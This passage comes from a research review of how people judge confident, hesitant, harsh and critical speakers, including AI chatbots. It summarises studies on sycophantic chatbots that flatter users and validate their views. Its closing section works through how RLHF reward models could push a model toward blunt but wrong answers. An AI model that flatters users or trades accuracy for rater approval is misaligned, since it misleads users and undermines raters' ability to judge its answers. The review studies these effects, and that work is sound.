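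Both accounts predict that a listener who knows nothing else will believe the more confident speaker. Their predictions differ once the listener discovers a mistake. If people simply follow confidence, they should still believe a confident speaker more than a hesitant one who made the same mistake. If people care whether confidence matches accuracy, the confident speaker should lose more trust than the hesitant one.

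### Confident witnesses who were wrong

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested these predictions with invented courtroom testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett (2007) describes both experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students read a transcript about a campus theft. They found a confident key witness more credible than an uncertain one when the witness made no mistake, but less credible when the witness turned out to be wrong about the time the thief left the room.

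In the second, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. At first they favoured the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they favoured the uncertain one. The confident witness's mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it showed that this witness could be sure and wrong.

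Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, asked whether listeners also consider the evidence behind a speaker's confidence. Participants read two witnesses' conflicting accounts of a car accident. Both witnesses identified the same man as a passenger, but only one was sure. In one experiment, 108 participants learned that both witnesses had identified the wrong man, and then that the real passenger was his identical twin. In the other, 109 learned that both were right, and then that neither could have seen the passenger's face. At each stage, participants rated the witnesses' credibility from 1 to 6.

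| What participants knew | Confident witness | Hesitant witness |
|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | |
| Testimony only | 4.38 | 3.79 |
| Both were wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 |
| The passenger had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 |
| *Second experiment* | | |
| Testimony only | 4.42 | 4.03 |
| Both were right | 4.79 | 4.10 |
| Neither could see the passenger's face | 3.43 | 3.94 |

The confident witness lost credibility for being wrong but regained most of it when the mistake was understandable. A witness who had only guessed lost credibility even when the guess was right. Participants therefore seemed to judge whether the witness had good reason to feel sure, as well as whether the testimony was correct. By this standard, the scathing reviewer's mistake would be forgivable if the founder's plan had said the parking permit cost $400 a week. But the plan gave a monthly fee, so the reviewer had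 no good reason to be so sure.

The hesitant witness's rating hardly changed in either experiment. Pozzi and Mazzarella take this as a sign that participants didn't find a hesitant speaker insincere, even one who turned out to be right. This is some evidence that a confident manner does more to make a statement seem well founded than to make the speaker seem honest.

Tracking how well a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy takes effort. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments in which adults used this information but children aged five and six did not. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment in which two witnesses were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other only when right. Adults later believed the second witness, but when they had to do another mental task at the same time, they believed the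 witness who was always confident, as the children did. Raters who work quickly through many long answers may fall back on confidence for the same reason, though the experiment didn't test this.

### When checking is free, costly or impossible

In the witness experiments, participants learned which witnesses had been wrong. In *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013), Sah, Moore and MacCoun tested what happens when people don't get this information or have to pay for it.

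In the first study, 184 people estimated the weights of strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, then gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average, and hesitant ones 30%. Over the first five photographs, accurate advisers always named the right range, while inaccurate ones missed it by two to four ranges each time. Participants could revise each estimate before they learned the true weight. They then judged five more photographs, for which the adviser gave no confidence level.

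At the end, participants rated the adviser's credibility from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including competence, trustworthiness and likeability. As the calibration account predicts, confident advisers scored higher than hesitant ones when they were accurate (4.00 against 3.67) but lower when they were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84).

Sah and colleagues also measured how far participants moved towards the advice:

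persuasiveness = change in the participant's estimate ÷ distance from the first estimate to the advice

Accurate advisers were more persuasive than inaccurate ones (0.84 against 0.54), while confidence made no significant difference. Persuasiveness is how far someone moves from their first guess toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 164 has a score of 0.7.

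The second study assigned 377 people to one of three conditions. Some learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, some never learned, and some could find out by giving up one ticket for a prize draw. A good estimate could earn at most two tickets. Half the advisers in each condition were again accurate and half inaccurate.

| Feedback on accuracy | Persuasiveness of confident advisers | Persuasiveness of hesitant advisers |
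|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Confidence made advisers significantly more persuasive when feedback on their accuracy was missing or costly, but not when it was free. With no feedback, inaccurate advisers were as persuasive as accurate ones, since participants had little besides confidence to judge them by.

The credibility ratings changed less. Without feedback, confident advisers scored only slightly higher than hesitant ones (3.54 against 3.20). When feedback cost money, confidence did not significantly affect the ratings, though it still made the advice more persuasive. Survey answers about trust in a confident adviser may therefore underestimate how much people follow that adviser.

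Confidence also made people less likely to check the advice. Only 35% of participants with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. Participants with confident advisers bought it an average of 0.63 times out of five, compared with 1.58 times for those with hesitant advisers. Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisers were about twice as persuasive as hesitant ones (0.83 against 0.42), but among those who did, confidence made no difference. This comparison between buyers and non-buyers is weaker evidence, because participants chose whether to buy feedback and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

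Checking a hesitant adviser first is reasonable if confidence usually reflects knowledge. In this experiment, confidence didn't reflect knowledge, and the participants who relied on it were the least likely to find out. A confident adviser who is often wrong can therefore keep their influence longer, because people have less reason to look for the mistakes.

Sah and colleagues compared nearly certain advisers with very unsure ones, and their participants were mostly students. Smaller differences in confidence may matter less, but they may also be harder to notice. In an earlier experiment by Price and Stone, two advisers always agreed on whether share prices would rise or fall, but one stated 15 percentage points more confidence. Participants preferred this adviser even though they saw the results. Sah and colleagues suggest that the exaggeration may have been too slight to notice.

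### Listeners who distrust certainty

Some people read high confidence as a bad sign. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and rated moderately confident forecasters as more expert. The experiments covered financial advice, product performance and sport, where outcomes are often hard to predict. When the context suggested that certainty was possible, high scorers no longer judged forecasters negatively for being highly confident.

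The repair-van plan illustrates this distinction. Nobody can be sure how many customers will come in winter, so a reflective founder might distrust a reviewer who sounds sure. But the plan states the price, the running costs and the permit fee, so a reviewer can reasonably be certain about the weekly profit on 20 repairs. The scathing review's mistake was in this calculation, where its confidence would look least suspicious.

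Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who made several predictions seemed more expert if their confidence varied. An adviser could even seem more expert by being less confident on average, as long as their confidence varied more. Variation suggests that the adviser can tell strong evidence from weak, while constant certainty does not. But an adviser could also vary their confidence at random, so listeners would still need to see how the predictions turned out to know whether the variation meant anything.

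### Confident wording in AI answers

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how confident wording affects readers of an AI model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable, and an explanation of how the model reached that verdict. Some explanations were sound, while others had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers also varied the wording. Hedged explanations used words such as "might" and "seems", neutral ones used "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones used "definitely" and "it is evident that".

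| Wording | Reported an error | Agreed with verdict (1–7) | Trusted the model (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Participants were significantly less likely to report an error when the wording was confident than when it was neutral, but tone hardly affected their agreement or trust. As in the weight-guessing study, confidence reduced scrutiny, and asking participants about trust would not have revealed this.

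The percentages in the table seem to include both sound and flawed explanations. Participants reported a problem in about 58% of flawed explanations, averaged over the three kinds of error, and wrongly reported one in 15.5% of sound explanations. Confident wording may therefore have made them less willing to report any error, as well as worse at noticing real ones. The effect was largest for missing steps, which participants noticed only 39% of the time across all three tones. Readers may find it just as hard to notice when a harsh review leaves out a plan's strengths.

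People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as those who had read a sound explanation (3.12 against 3.23), so they gave no sign of unease about the answer. Those who reported an error trusted the model much less (1.99). The researchers didn't control who noticed an error, so this comparison can't show that noticing caused the distrust.

Hedging can make people more careful. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants read exchanges in which one partner told another where to place puzzle pieces, and then judged the latest move. They accepted 78.3% of wrong moves when the messages were generic and 36.4% when the messages were hedged. More detailed messages without hedging lowered the figure to 57.1%, so detail also helps readers notice mistakes.

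People can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence if they find out whether its answers were right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answers were correct, and told them the truth after each of 50 judgments. In one version, the AI's stated confidence was typically about 88% when its answer was right and 50% when it was wrong. Participants who saw this version accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% in the last ten judgments.

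The researchers designed the task to be learnable, since someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time. Learning was much harder when the AI was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and 44% of the participants who saw that version failed to learn the pattern well. If an AI's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, users could learn only to ignore how sure it sounds.

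Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn from conversation which AI assistants to trust. Participants answered difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. The experiments didn't vary the assistants' confidence, but they show that talking at length with an AI doesn't replace feedback on whether it was right.

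### Does refusing to answer earn trust?

An AI model can also signal the limits of its knowledge by declining to answer. If people judge speakers by their calibration, they might find a model's other answers more believable after it has declined to answer a few questions.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with 599 people, who each saw a system's responses to 18 questions. The system refused zero, two or four of the questions, depending on the condition, and half of the answers it gave were false. Some participants also saw a reason for each refusal, such as conflicting information.

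Refusals did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate, whether it refused often or rarely, and they did not make it seem more confident in those answers. Participants could partly tell true answers from false ones, rating the true ones about 0.8 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and refusals didn't change this difference.

However, the refusing system was no more accurate than the system that always answered, so participants had no reason to give it more credit. The result shows that a few refusals don't automatically make a system look careful, so a developer can't count on them to win trust. It doesn't show whether people would overlook refusals that removed a model's worst answers.

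Participants were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers satisfied them more than refusals did, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. An explanation raised the score to 1.9 when refusals were rare but made no significant difference when they were more frequent. People can therefore be more satisfied with a definite answer they doubt than with no answer, so satisfaction ratings are a poor measure of what they believe.

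### Criticism without a known outcome

A rater who reads one confident critique and never learns whether the repair van made a profit is in the same position as Sah's participants without feedback. The rater can't tell from the critique how often its author is wrong when certain. In this position, both the confidence heuristic and the calibration account predict that the rater will find a confident critique more credible than a less confident one.

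The rater can check some claims, but doing so takes time, and redoing the sum for the repair van takes about a minute. The rater's position is closer to the condition in which participants could pay for feedback, where those with a confident adviser were less likely to buy it. The scathing review's confidence could therefore make its verdict more persuasive and also make the rater less likely to find the mistake.

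Seeing two reviews that disagree might prompt the rater to check, while a single review would not. But disagreement doesn't remove the advantage of confidence. Before receiving any feedback, about 64% of participants in Pozzi and Mazzarella's two experiments believed the confident witness over the hesitant one who contradicted him.

These experiments used weight estimates, testimony and explanations of moral verdicts, not criticism of someone's work. Confidence might add less to a critic's credibility than to a witness's, because readers could take the critic's certainty for hostility. The experiments also varied speakers' confidence but not their harshness, so they give no reason to expect that people would find a harsh but hesitant review more credible.

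## How do people judge an AI that is harsh or critical?

People judge a critical AI differently depending on whom it criticizes. When an AI marks a stranger's work too harshly, people who check the mark correct it slightly less than if a colleague had given it. People tend to trust an AI less when it opposes their views or conduct, and they may call it biased. Neither finding shows that harshness makes an AI seem honest, and few of the experiments measured perceived honesty.

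### A wrong mark from a colleague or an algorithm

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to check the mark on a pupil's exercise. Each teacher saw an exercise from their own subject area, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always three points off. In the harsh version, the pupil had four correct answers and deserved an 8; in the lenient version, the pupil had one and deserved a 2. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an algorithm had. All the teachers then gave their own mark.

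The researchers measured the remaining error, the difference between the teacher's mark and the deserved mark. A teacher who kept the 5 left an error of three points, and one who corrected it fully left none.

| Suggested mark | Remaining error, "colleague" | Remaining error, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues found that the algorithm label increased the remaining error for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22%. The unadjusted difference in the table is 0.20 points, or about 14%. The label had no detectable effect on lenient marks. The estimate was a decrease of 0.11 points, but the confidence interval runs from a decrease of 0.63 to an increase of 0.41, so there could still be a sizeable effect in either direction.

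The teachers corrected harsh marks more than lenient ones, whether the marks were attributed to an algorithm or a colleague. On average, they removed 47% of the error from the algorithm's harsh marks and 40% from its lenient ones. For a colleague's marks, the figures were 54% and 36%, so the difference was smaller under the algorithm label.

The comparison between harsh and lenient marks has a weakness, because the pupils' work also differed. Some teachers may dislike giving a child 2 out of 10, regardless of who suggested a 5, so the larger errors for lenient marks could come from sympathy for weak pupils rather than trust in lenient graders. Still, the results give no sign that teachers generally defer to harsh marks.

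The suggested mark was also a bare number, harsh only in that it was lower than the work deserved. The experiment therefore can't show how teachers would respond to a scathing comment. Because the list of correct answers made the mistake easy to see, the experiment mainly tested whether teachers were willing to overrule a grader, not whether they could spot a subtle error.

### Did harshness make the algorithm seem competent?

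After giving their mark, the teachers rated the grader from −5 to +5 on ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and on whether they understood the reasoning behind the mark. They rated a colleague's ability above the algorithm's in both versions, but the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. Goulas and colleagues suggest that this is because harshness signals competence, and cite Amabile's finding that negative book reviewers seemed more intelligent.

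Their other results suggest instead that the gap between colleague and algorithm narrowed because harshness made the colleague look worse, not because it made the algorithm look better. Teachers' opinions of a colleague depended on whether the colleague had been harsh or lenient, while their opinions of the algorithm stayed about the same. Averaged over both labels, harsh graders scored 0.67 for ability and lenient ones 1.03, and harsh graders also scored lower on the other four ratings.

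The researchers also estimated that perceived ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks and responsibility for 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated each one separately and the ratings overlap. They explain the 73% by saying that the algorithm label was associated with higher perceived ability, which made teachers more willing to leave the mark unchanged. But this conflicts with their finding that teachers thought the algorithm less able than a colleague.

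The order of the questions is another reason for doubt. Teachers rated the grader after deciding on a mark, so those who had kept the 5 may have rated the grader more highly to justify their decision. Goulas and colleagues describe this part of the evidence as only suggestive.

Another possible explanation is that people suspect a harsh colleague of carelessness or ill will but don't suspect an algorithm of having motives. This would fit the research in which people disliked messengers of bad news partly because they imagined bad intentions. But teachers' ratings of the grader's intentions explained little of the label's effect on harsh marks, and that share was not statistically significant, so suspected ill will was probably not the main reason.

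The teachers weren't keen on AI grading in general. On the same scale, their average answer was 0.03 on whether AI can grade fairly and −1.03 on whether they would be willing to let it grade. Among those who commented with reservations, about three in four worried that AI would overlook a pupil's circumstances, such as illness or problems at home. A person can therefore let more of an AI's harsh verdict stand without thinking highly of the AI.

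Similarly, a bank employee who reviews an AI's unfairly low score for the repair-van founder's business plan might raise it by less than if a colleague had given the score. The founder would be worse off even if the employee never thought of the AI as honest. Goulas and colleagues didn't ask about honesty, and the closest ratings they collected were for fairness and intentions.

### When an AI opposes the user's opinions

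People judge an AI much less favorably when it argues with them. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues had people discuss political topics with chatbots. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first gave their views on a topic such as gun control. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to validate their views, or one instructed to challenge them.

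The September 2025 version of the paper reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They also preferred the validating chatbots and chose to interact with them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes the two kinds of chatbot as equally biased in opposite directions and calls the participants' uneven judgment a "bias blind spot".

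Participants correctly saw bias in the disagreeable chatbots, which had instructions to challenge them whatever they believed. But they wrongly saw no bias in a chatbot that was just as slanted toward agreeing with them. If people treated opposition as a sign of independence, participants should have seen no bias in the disagreeable chatbots and suspected the one that took their side.

But people may be especially hard on critics when the topic is politics. Someone who feels strongly about gun control may see anyone on the other side as partisan, while a founder may not see a critic of the repair van that way. The experiments also varied whether the chatbot agreed, not how bluntly it spoke, and a chatbot can disagree politely.

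A smaller study shows how disagreement can damage trust on a technical question. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on problems with two chatbots, one of them sycophantic. A chatbot told one participant that the problem was overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. The participant disagreed and later rated that chatbot as unreliable. The study presents this as under-reliance, meaning too little trust in useful advice.

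Most participants in that study couldn't tell the two chatbots' styles apart. Five noticed slight differences but attributed them to features such as formatting, tone or depth of explanation. People may therefore react to disagreement without recognizing that one chatbot is generally more agreeable than another. If so, users wouldn't credit a critical chatbot for its independence, because they wouldn't notice that the other one was flattering them.

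### Influence without approval

A chatbot that users think poorly of can still influence them. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, conversations with disagreeable chatbots made participants' views less extreme and less certain, even though participants thought those chatbots were highly biased.

Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern with their "objective" model, which participants trusted less than the baseline. Participants became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective model, compared with 3.6% with the baseline. This difference is less certain after accounting for the number of outcomes the researchers tested, and the average change in confidence did not differ significantly between the two models.

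Naveed and Fain also ran an experiment in which the AI criticized participants' own writing. They asked 198 people to draft two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Participants got feedback from one of the four versions of the AI at least twice and revised their drafts themselves. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with about 7 for those who used the mildly sycophantic version, but an automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails.

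These results complicate the use of trust ratings. A user may call a critic biased or untrustworthy and still accept some of the criticism, and a high rating may show only that the user enjoyed the conversation. Rathje and colleagues partly separated these effects. They found that people's attitudes became more extreme because of one-sided facts, while people enjoyed the conversations because of validation.

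### Trust in an AI that takes the user's side

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, come closer to measuring perceived honesty. The 2,405 participants read or received advice about personal conflicts. They preferred the sycophantic models to the critical ones and trusted them more.

An earlier version of the paper describes two of the three experiments in detail. In one, 804 people imagined they had posted to an online forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided that the post's author was in the wrong. Participants read an AI answer that either agreed with the forum or told them they had done nothing wrong. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot.

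Participants rated the AI on "moral trust", a scale that averages six qualities: being moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, and having integrity and goodwill. The flattering AI scored 6% higher than the critical one in the imagined conflicts and 9% higher in the real ones. If people saw criticism as a strong sign of honesty, the critical AI should have gained on truthfulness and integrity. The average could hide such a gain if the critical AI lost enough on consideration and goodwill.

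The choice of comparison also matters, because the critical chatbot in the live conversations had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A user who had behaved well would have been right to trust it less. This explanation works less well for the imagined conflicts, where the critical answer matched the forum's verdict. Participants trusted that answer less even though most people would probably have considered it correct.

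Tone seems to have affected trust in the imagined conflicts. The researchers presented each answer either in a machine-like style or in the style of a close friend. In the machine-like style, the flattering answer led by 0.61 points on the 0-to-7 moral-trust scale. In the friendly style, the published estimates imply that this lead almost disappeared, mainly because friendly wording made participants trust the critical answer more. The estimate is imprecise, and friendly wording could have reduced the lead by anywhere from 0.10 to 1.16 points. Still, the result suggests that people distrusted the critical answer partly because it sounded cold.

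This finding is specific to moral trust. Tone didn't change how much the answers affected participants' view of who was in the wrong, and the *Science* version reports that the overall effects held after accounting for style. They also held whether people thought the answer came from an AI or a human. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that neither a neutral tone nor an AI label weakened the effect of flattery. So knowing that flattery comes from an AI doesn't seem to make people much more suspicious of it.

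Some participants called the flattering model "fair" and credited it with an "honest assessment" and guidance "free from bias". Users of the flattering and critical models did not detectably differ in how often they mentioned objectivity, so an AI doesn't have to disagree with people to seem objective.

People may also judge a critical answer less favorably because they don't expect one. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In Kim and Goodman's experiments, critics of products seemed less credible where people expected praise. Users accustomed to agreeable chatbots may likewise take a critical answer as a sign that the chatbot has misunderstood them. Cheng and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that preferences could shift if users knew a model was flattering them, just as people stop trusting a friend whose support turns out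 to be insincere.

### Do people want more flattery?

People prefer an agreeable AI to a hostile one, but they don't necessarily want as much flattery as possible. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 decision tasks, which included moral and non-moral questions, both simple and complex. The AI used flattering language and disproportionately offered considerations that supported what users were already inclined to do, but participants didn't prefer a more sycophantic version.

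The AI's advice also tended to move people away from their initial leanings, contrary to what most experts surveyed for the study had predicted. Greater sycophancy weakened this effect, but the information in the advice generally outweighed the influence of the sycophancy.

Naveed and Fain's participants didn't rate the two sycophantic versions any higher than the baseline for respect, satisfaction or trust either. But the baseline was already agreeable. In three published tests, it gave the answer that matched the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time, whereas a neutral model would do so about half the time.

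These studies suggest that opposing users lowers an AI's ratings more reliably than extra flattery raises them. A developer might therefore be able to make a model somewhat less flattering without losing users' trust, provided it doesn't seem to be arguing against them. The studies mostly compared a few fixed versions of a model and didn't test how much flattery a developer could remove.

### The same criticism in softer wording

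In most of these experiments, the critical AI reached a different conclusion from the agreeable one, so participants may have been reacting to the conclusion and not the wording. Isley and colleagues tested the wording separately by showing 200 people pairs of replies to forum posts about personal conflicts. Both replies told the poster they were in the wrong, but one was a rewrite of the other, designed to be more receptive. The original came from either a person or an AI model, and the replies had no labels.

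Participants rated the quality of each reply on a seven-point scale. They also said which reply the author would be more likely to listen to, and which commenter they would rather ask for advice themselves. They answered these two questions on a scale from −2 (definitely the original) to +2 (definitely the rewrite).

| Measure | Rewrite of a human reply | Rewrite of an AI reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality | 1.50 | 0.13 |
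| Author more likely to listen | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Preferred source of advice | 0.99 | 0.20 |

Participants clearly preferred softer versions of the human replies but only slightly preferred softer versions of the AI ones. The likely reason is that the AI replies were already much more receptive than the human ones. Across all the posts, participants preferred the softer version less strongly when the original was more receptive. The replies weren't labeled as human or AI, so the difference can't come from participants holding people and machines to different standards.

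Some of the human comments that Isley and colleagues collected were harsh. One accused a parent of being unable to discuss difficult subjects with their daughter and told them to grow up. Removing such hostility may improve a reply a great deal, while adding tact to an already considerate reply achieves little. A language model produced the rewrites, so the human replies may also have improved because they were better written.

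Participants still rated the softened human replies 1.66 points above the originals in the roughly 62% of cases where they themselves thought the author was in the wrong. Sympathy for the author therefore doesn't explain the preference, and people can agree with a criticism but still dislike a harsh version of it.

The experiment by Isley and colleagues is good evidence against the idea that people prefer harsh wording, but it doesn't test whether they see harsh wording as a sign of honesty. The researchers didn't ask which reply seemed more honest, and a participant could have found the harsh comment more honest and still thought it worse.

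### Direct and polite chatbots

In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, Brummernhenrich, Paulus and Jucks (2025) had 284 university students read a dialogue in which a chatbot or a human teacher gave another student polite or direct feedback. The students rated polite feedback-givers as warmer and more benevolent, but rated direct ones higher on agency, which covers qualities such as assertiveness and competence. This resembles Amabile's finding that negative reviewers seemed capable but unkind.

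The students also rated expertise and integrity. Integrity is the closest of these qualities to honesty, but Brummernhenrich and colleagues highlight differences in benevolence, warmth and agency. They were also surprised to find that readers thought the chatbot was less benevolent than the teacher.

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) had participants receive the criticism themselves. Each of the 158 participants imagined two situations in which they planned to ignore good advice. In one, they had high blood pressure but planned to eat a large fast-food meal. When they told a chatbot their plan, it replied in one of three styles.

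The direct chatbot told participants what not to do and what to do instead. The polite one suggested an alternative, with phrases such as "you might consider". A third seemed to let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself, as in "a less necessary... I mean, a large TV purchase". The researchers designed these slips to seem spontaneous and authentic, which makes them a form of performed candor. Participants rated their reactions on a seven-point scale.

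| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Surprise | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.26 | 2.62 |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 3.44 |
| Slips | 2.39 | 2.83 | 2.52 | 3.00 |

The direct chatbot made participants angrier than the polite one and seemed less persuasive to them, though average anger was low in every group. Participants also rated it as a greater threat to their freedom, on a measure that included whether the message had tried to manipulate or pressure them. This is some evidence that people don't take a chatbot's directness as a sign that it has no hidden agenda.

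The apparent slips made the chatbot seem more human and surprising, but they angered people about as much as direct criticism did and were less persuasive than politeness. Cox and colleagues did not measure whether the slips made the chatbot seem sincere, the intended effect of performed candor.

The direct messages were also commands, such as "You should not buy a new larger television." A chatbot could state a problem just as explicitly without giving orders, for example by telling the user that a meal contains too much salt for someone with high blood pressure. Some of the polite messages gave a reason, such as health or the environment, that the direct ones left out. The difference in persuasiveness may therefore come partly from the commanding tone and the missing reasons.

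Some participants found the polite chatbot boring. Cox and colleagues also cite earlier research on robots that encourage people to exercise. In that research, people found polite robots friendly but sometimes disingenuous, while impolite robots made them feel more competitive and work harder.

### Targets, bystanders and honesty

Bystanders in these experiments didn't prefer harshness, even though they have less reason than targets to resent criticism. Isley and colleagues' participants preferred softer wording even when they agreed with the verdict, and Goulas and colleagues' teachers corrected harsh marks more than lenient ones. The closest result to an advantage for a blunt critic was that students saw more agency in direct feedback.

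None of the researchers showed the same AI criticism to both its target and a bystander, so differences between the studies could also come from the subject matter or the questions asked. The table lists who judged the AI in each study and which reported measure is closest to honesty.

| Study | Who judged the AI | Closest measure to honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | Bystanders | None (fairness and intentions) |
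| Isley and colleagues | Bystanders | None |
| Brummernhenrich and colleagues | Bystanders | Integrity |
| Rathje and colleagues | People whose opinions it supported or opposed | Bias |
| Cheng and colleagues | Targets, real or imagined | Moral trust, including truthfulness and integrity |
| Naveed and Fain | People whose opinions it discussed | Trustworthiness |
| Cox and colleagues | Imagined targets | None (one question about manipulation) |

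The evidence that a critical AI seems more biased or less trustworthy therefore comes from people whose own opinions or behaviour were at issue. A rater who compares two reviews of a stranger's business plan is instead a bystander. Only Brummernhenrich and colleagues asked bystanders about a quality close to honesty, but they compared direct feedback with polite feedback, not a harsh verdict with a fair one.

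## Do the ratings used to train AI reward bluntness?

A reward model learns only which answer raters choose, not which they find more honest. Even a slight preference for bluntness could change how a model writes, since training can amplify it. But in the rating data that researchers have analysed, people favour agreement and a warm tone more often than criticism. Their choices do seem to reward confidence, which is one part of bluntness.

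### How choices become rewards

The standard formula for a reward model comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*))

Here *d* is the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B, and *e* is about 2.718. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. This S-shaped curve is called a logistic function. A reward of 5 means nothing by itself, because only the difference between rewards affects the probability.

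Developers have the choices and need the rewards, so they use the formula in the other direction. If raters choose A over B with probability *p*, then:

*d* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

In the formula, anything that makes raters more likely to choose an answer raises its reward, whether or not they know what influenced them. There are no separate terms for accuracy, tone or honesty.

### How a slight preference grows

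Suppose raters compare pairs of equally accurate reviews that differ only in bluntness, and they pick the blunter one 55% of the time. The blunter review then gets a reward 0.20 higher, which is the natural logarithm of the 55-to-45 odds.

Developers don't then train the language model to pursue reward without limit. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model's answers depart from those of the original model. If training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the result is:

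new odds of a blunt answer = old odds × e^(reward difference ÷ penalty weight)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of a blunt answer rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that was blunt in 10% of its answers would become blunt in 45%. The increase depends heavily on the penalty weight, which developers choose.

| Penalty weight | Odds of bluntness multiplied by | Blunt answers after training |
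|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |

Real training may stop well before this point, and real reward models also respond to length, layout and many other features. But the arithmetic shows how a preference too weak to notice in a few dozen ratings could change a model's usual style. If raters instead picked the blunter review only 45% of the time, a penalty weight of 0.1 would cut blunt answers from 10% to about 1.5%.

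### When a blunt wrong answer wins

Now suppose that raters also respond to accuracy. When two reviews differ only in accuracy, raters pick the correct one 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward of 0.41. When they differ only in bluntness, raters pick the blunt one 62% of the time, for a reward of 0.49. If the rewards add up, the possible reviews score as follows.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
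| Blunt | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Mild | 0.41 | 0 |

The blunt wrong review scores 0.08 higher than the mild correct one, so the formula predicts that raters will pick it 52% of the time. If a model could give only these two reviews and gave them equally often at first, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 would make it give the blunt wrong one about 70% of the time.

But a review that is both blunt and correct scores highest. If a model can write one, training pushes it to do so, with no loss of accuracy. Whether it can depends on which part of bluntness raters reward. If they reward plain wording, the model can write "The plan works and will make about $200 a week," which is direct, confident and correct. If they reward condemnation, the model can't satisfy them without being wrong, because the repair-van plan is sound.

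The blunt wrong review's narrow win also depends on the assumption that the rewards for accuracy and bluntness are added together. Raters would also prefer accuracy 60% of the time if one in five redid the sums and the others chose at random. If those who redid the sums always rejected the wrong review, and 62% of the others picked the blunter one, the blunt wrong review would get 0.8 × 62% = 49.6% of the choices and narrowly lose. If one rater in three redid the sums, it would get only 41%. A developer could therefore protect accuracy by getting more raters to check the sums, even if their taste for bluntness stayed the same.

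### Errors that assertive wording hides

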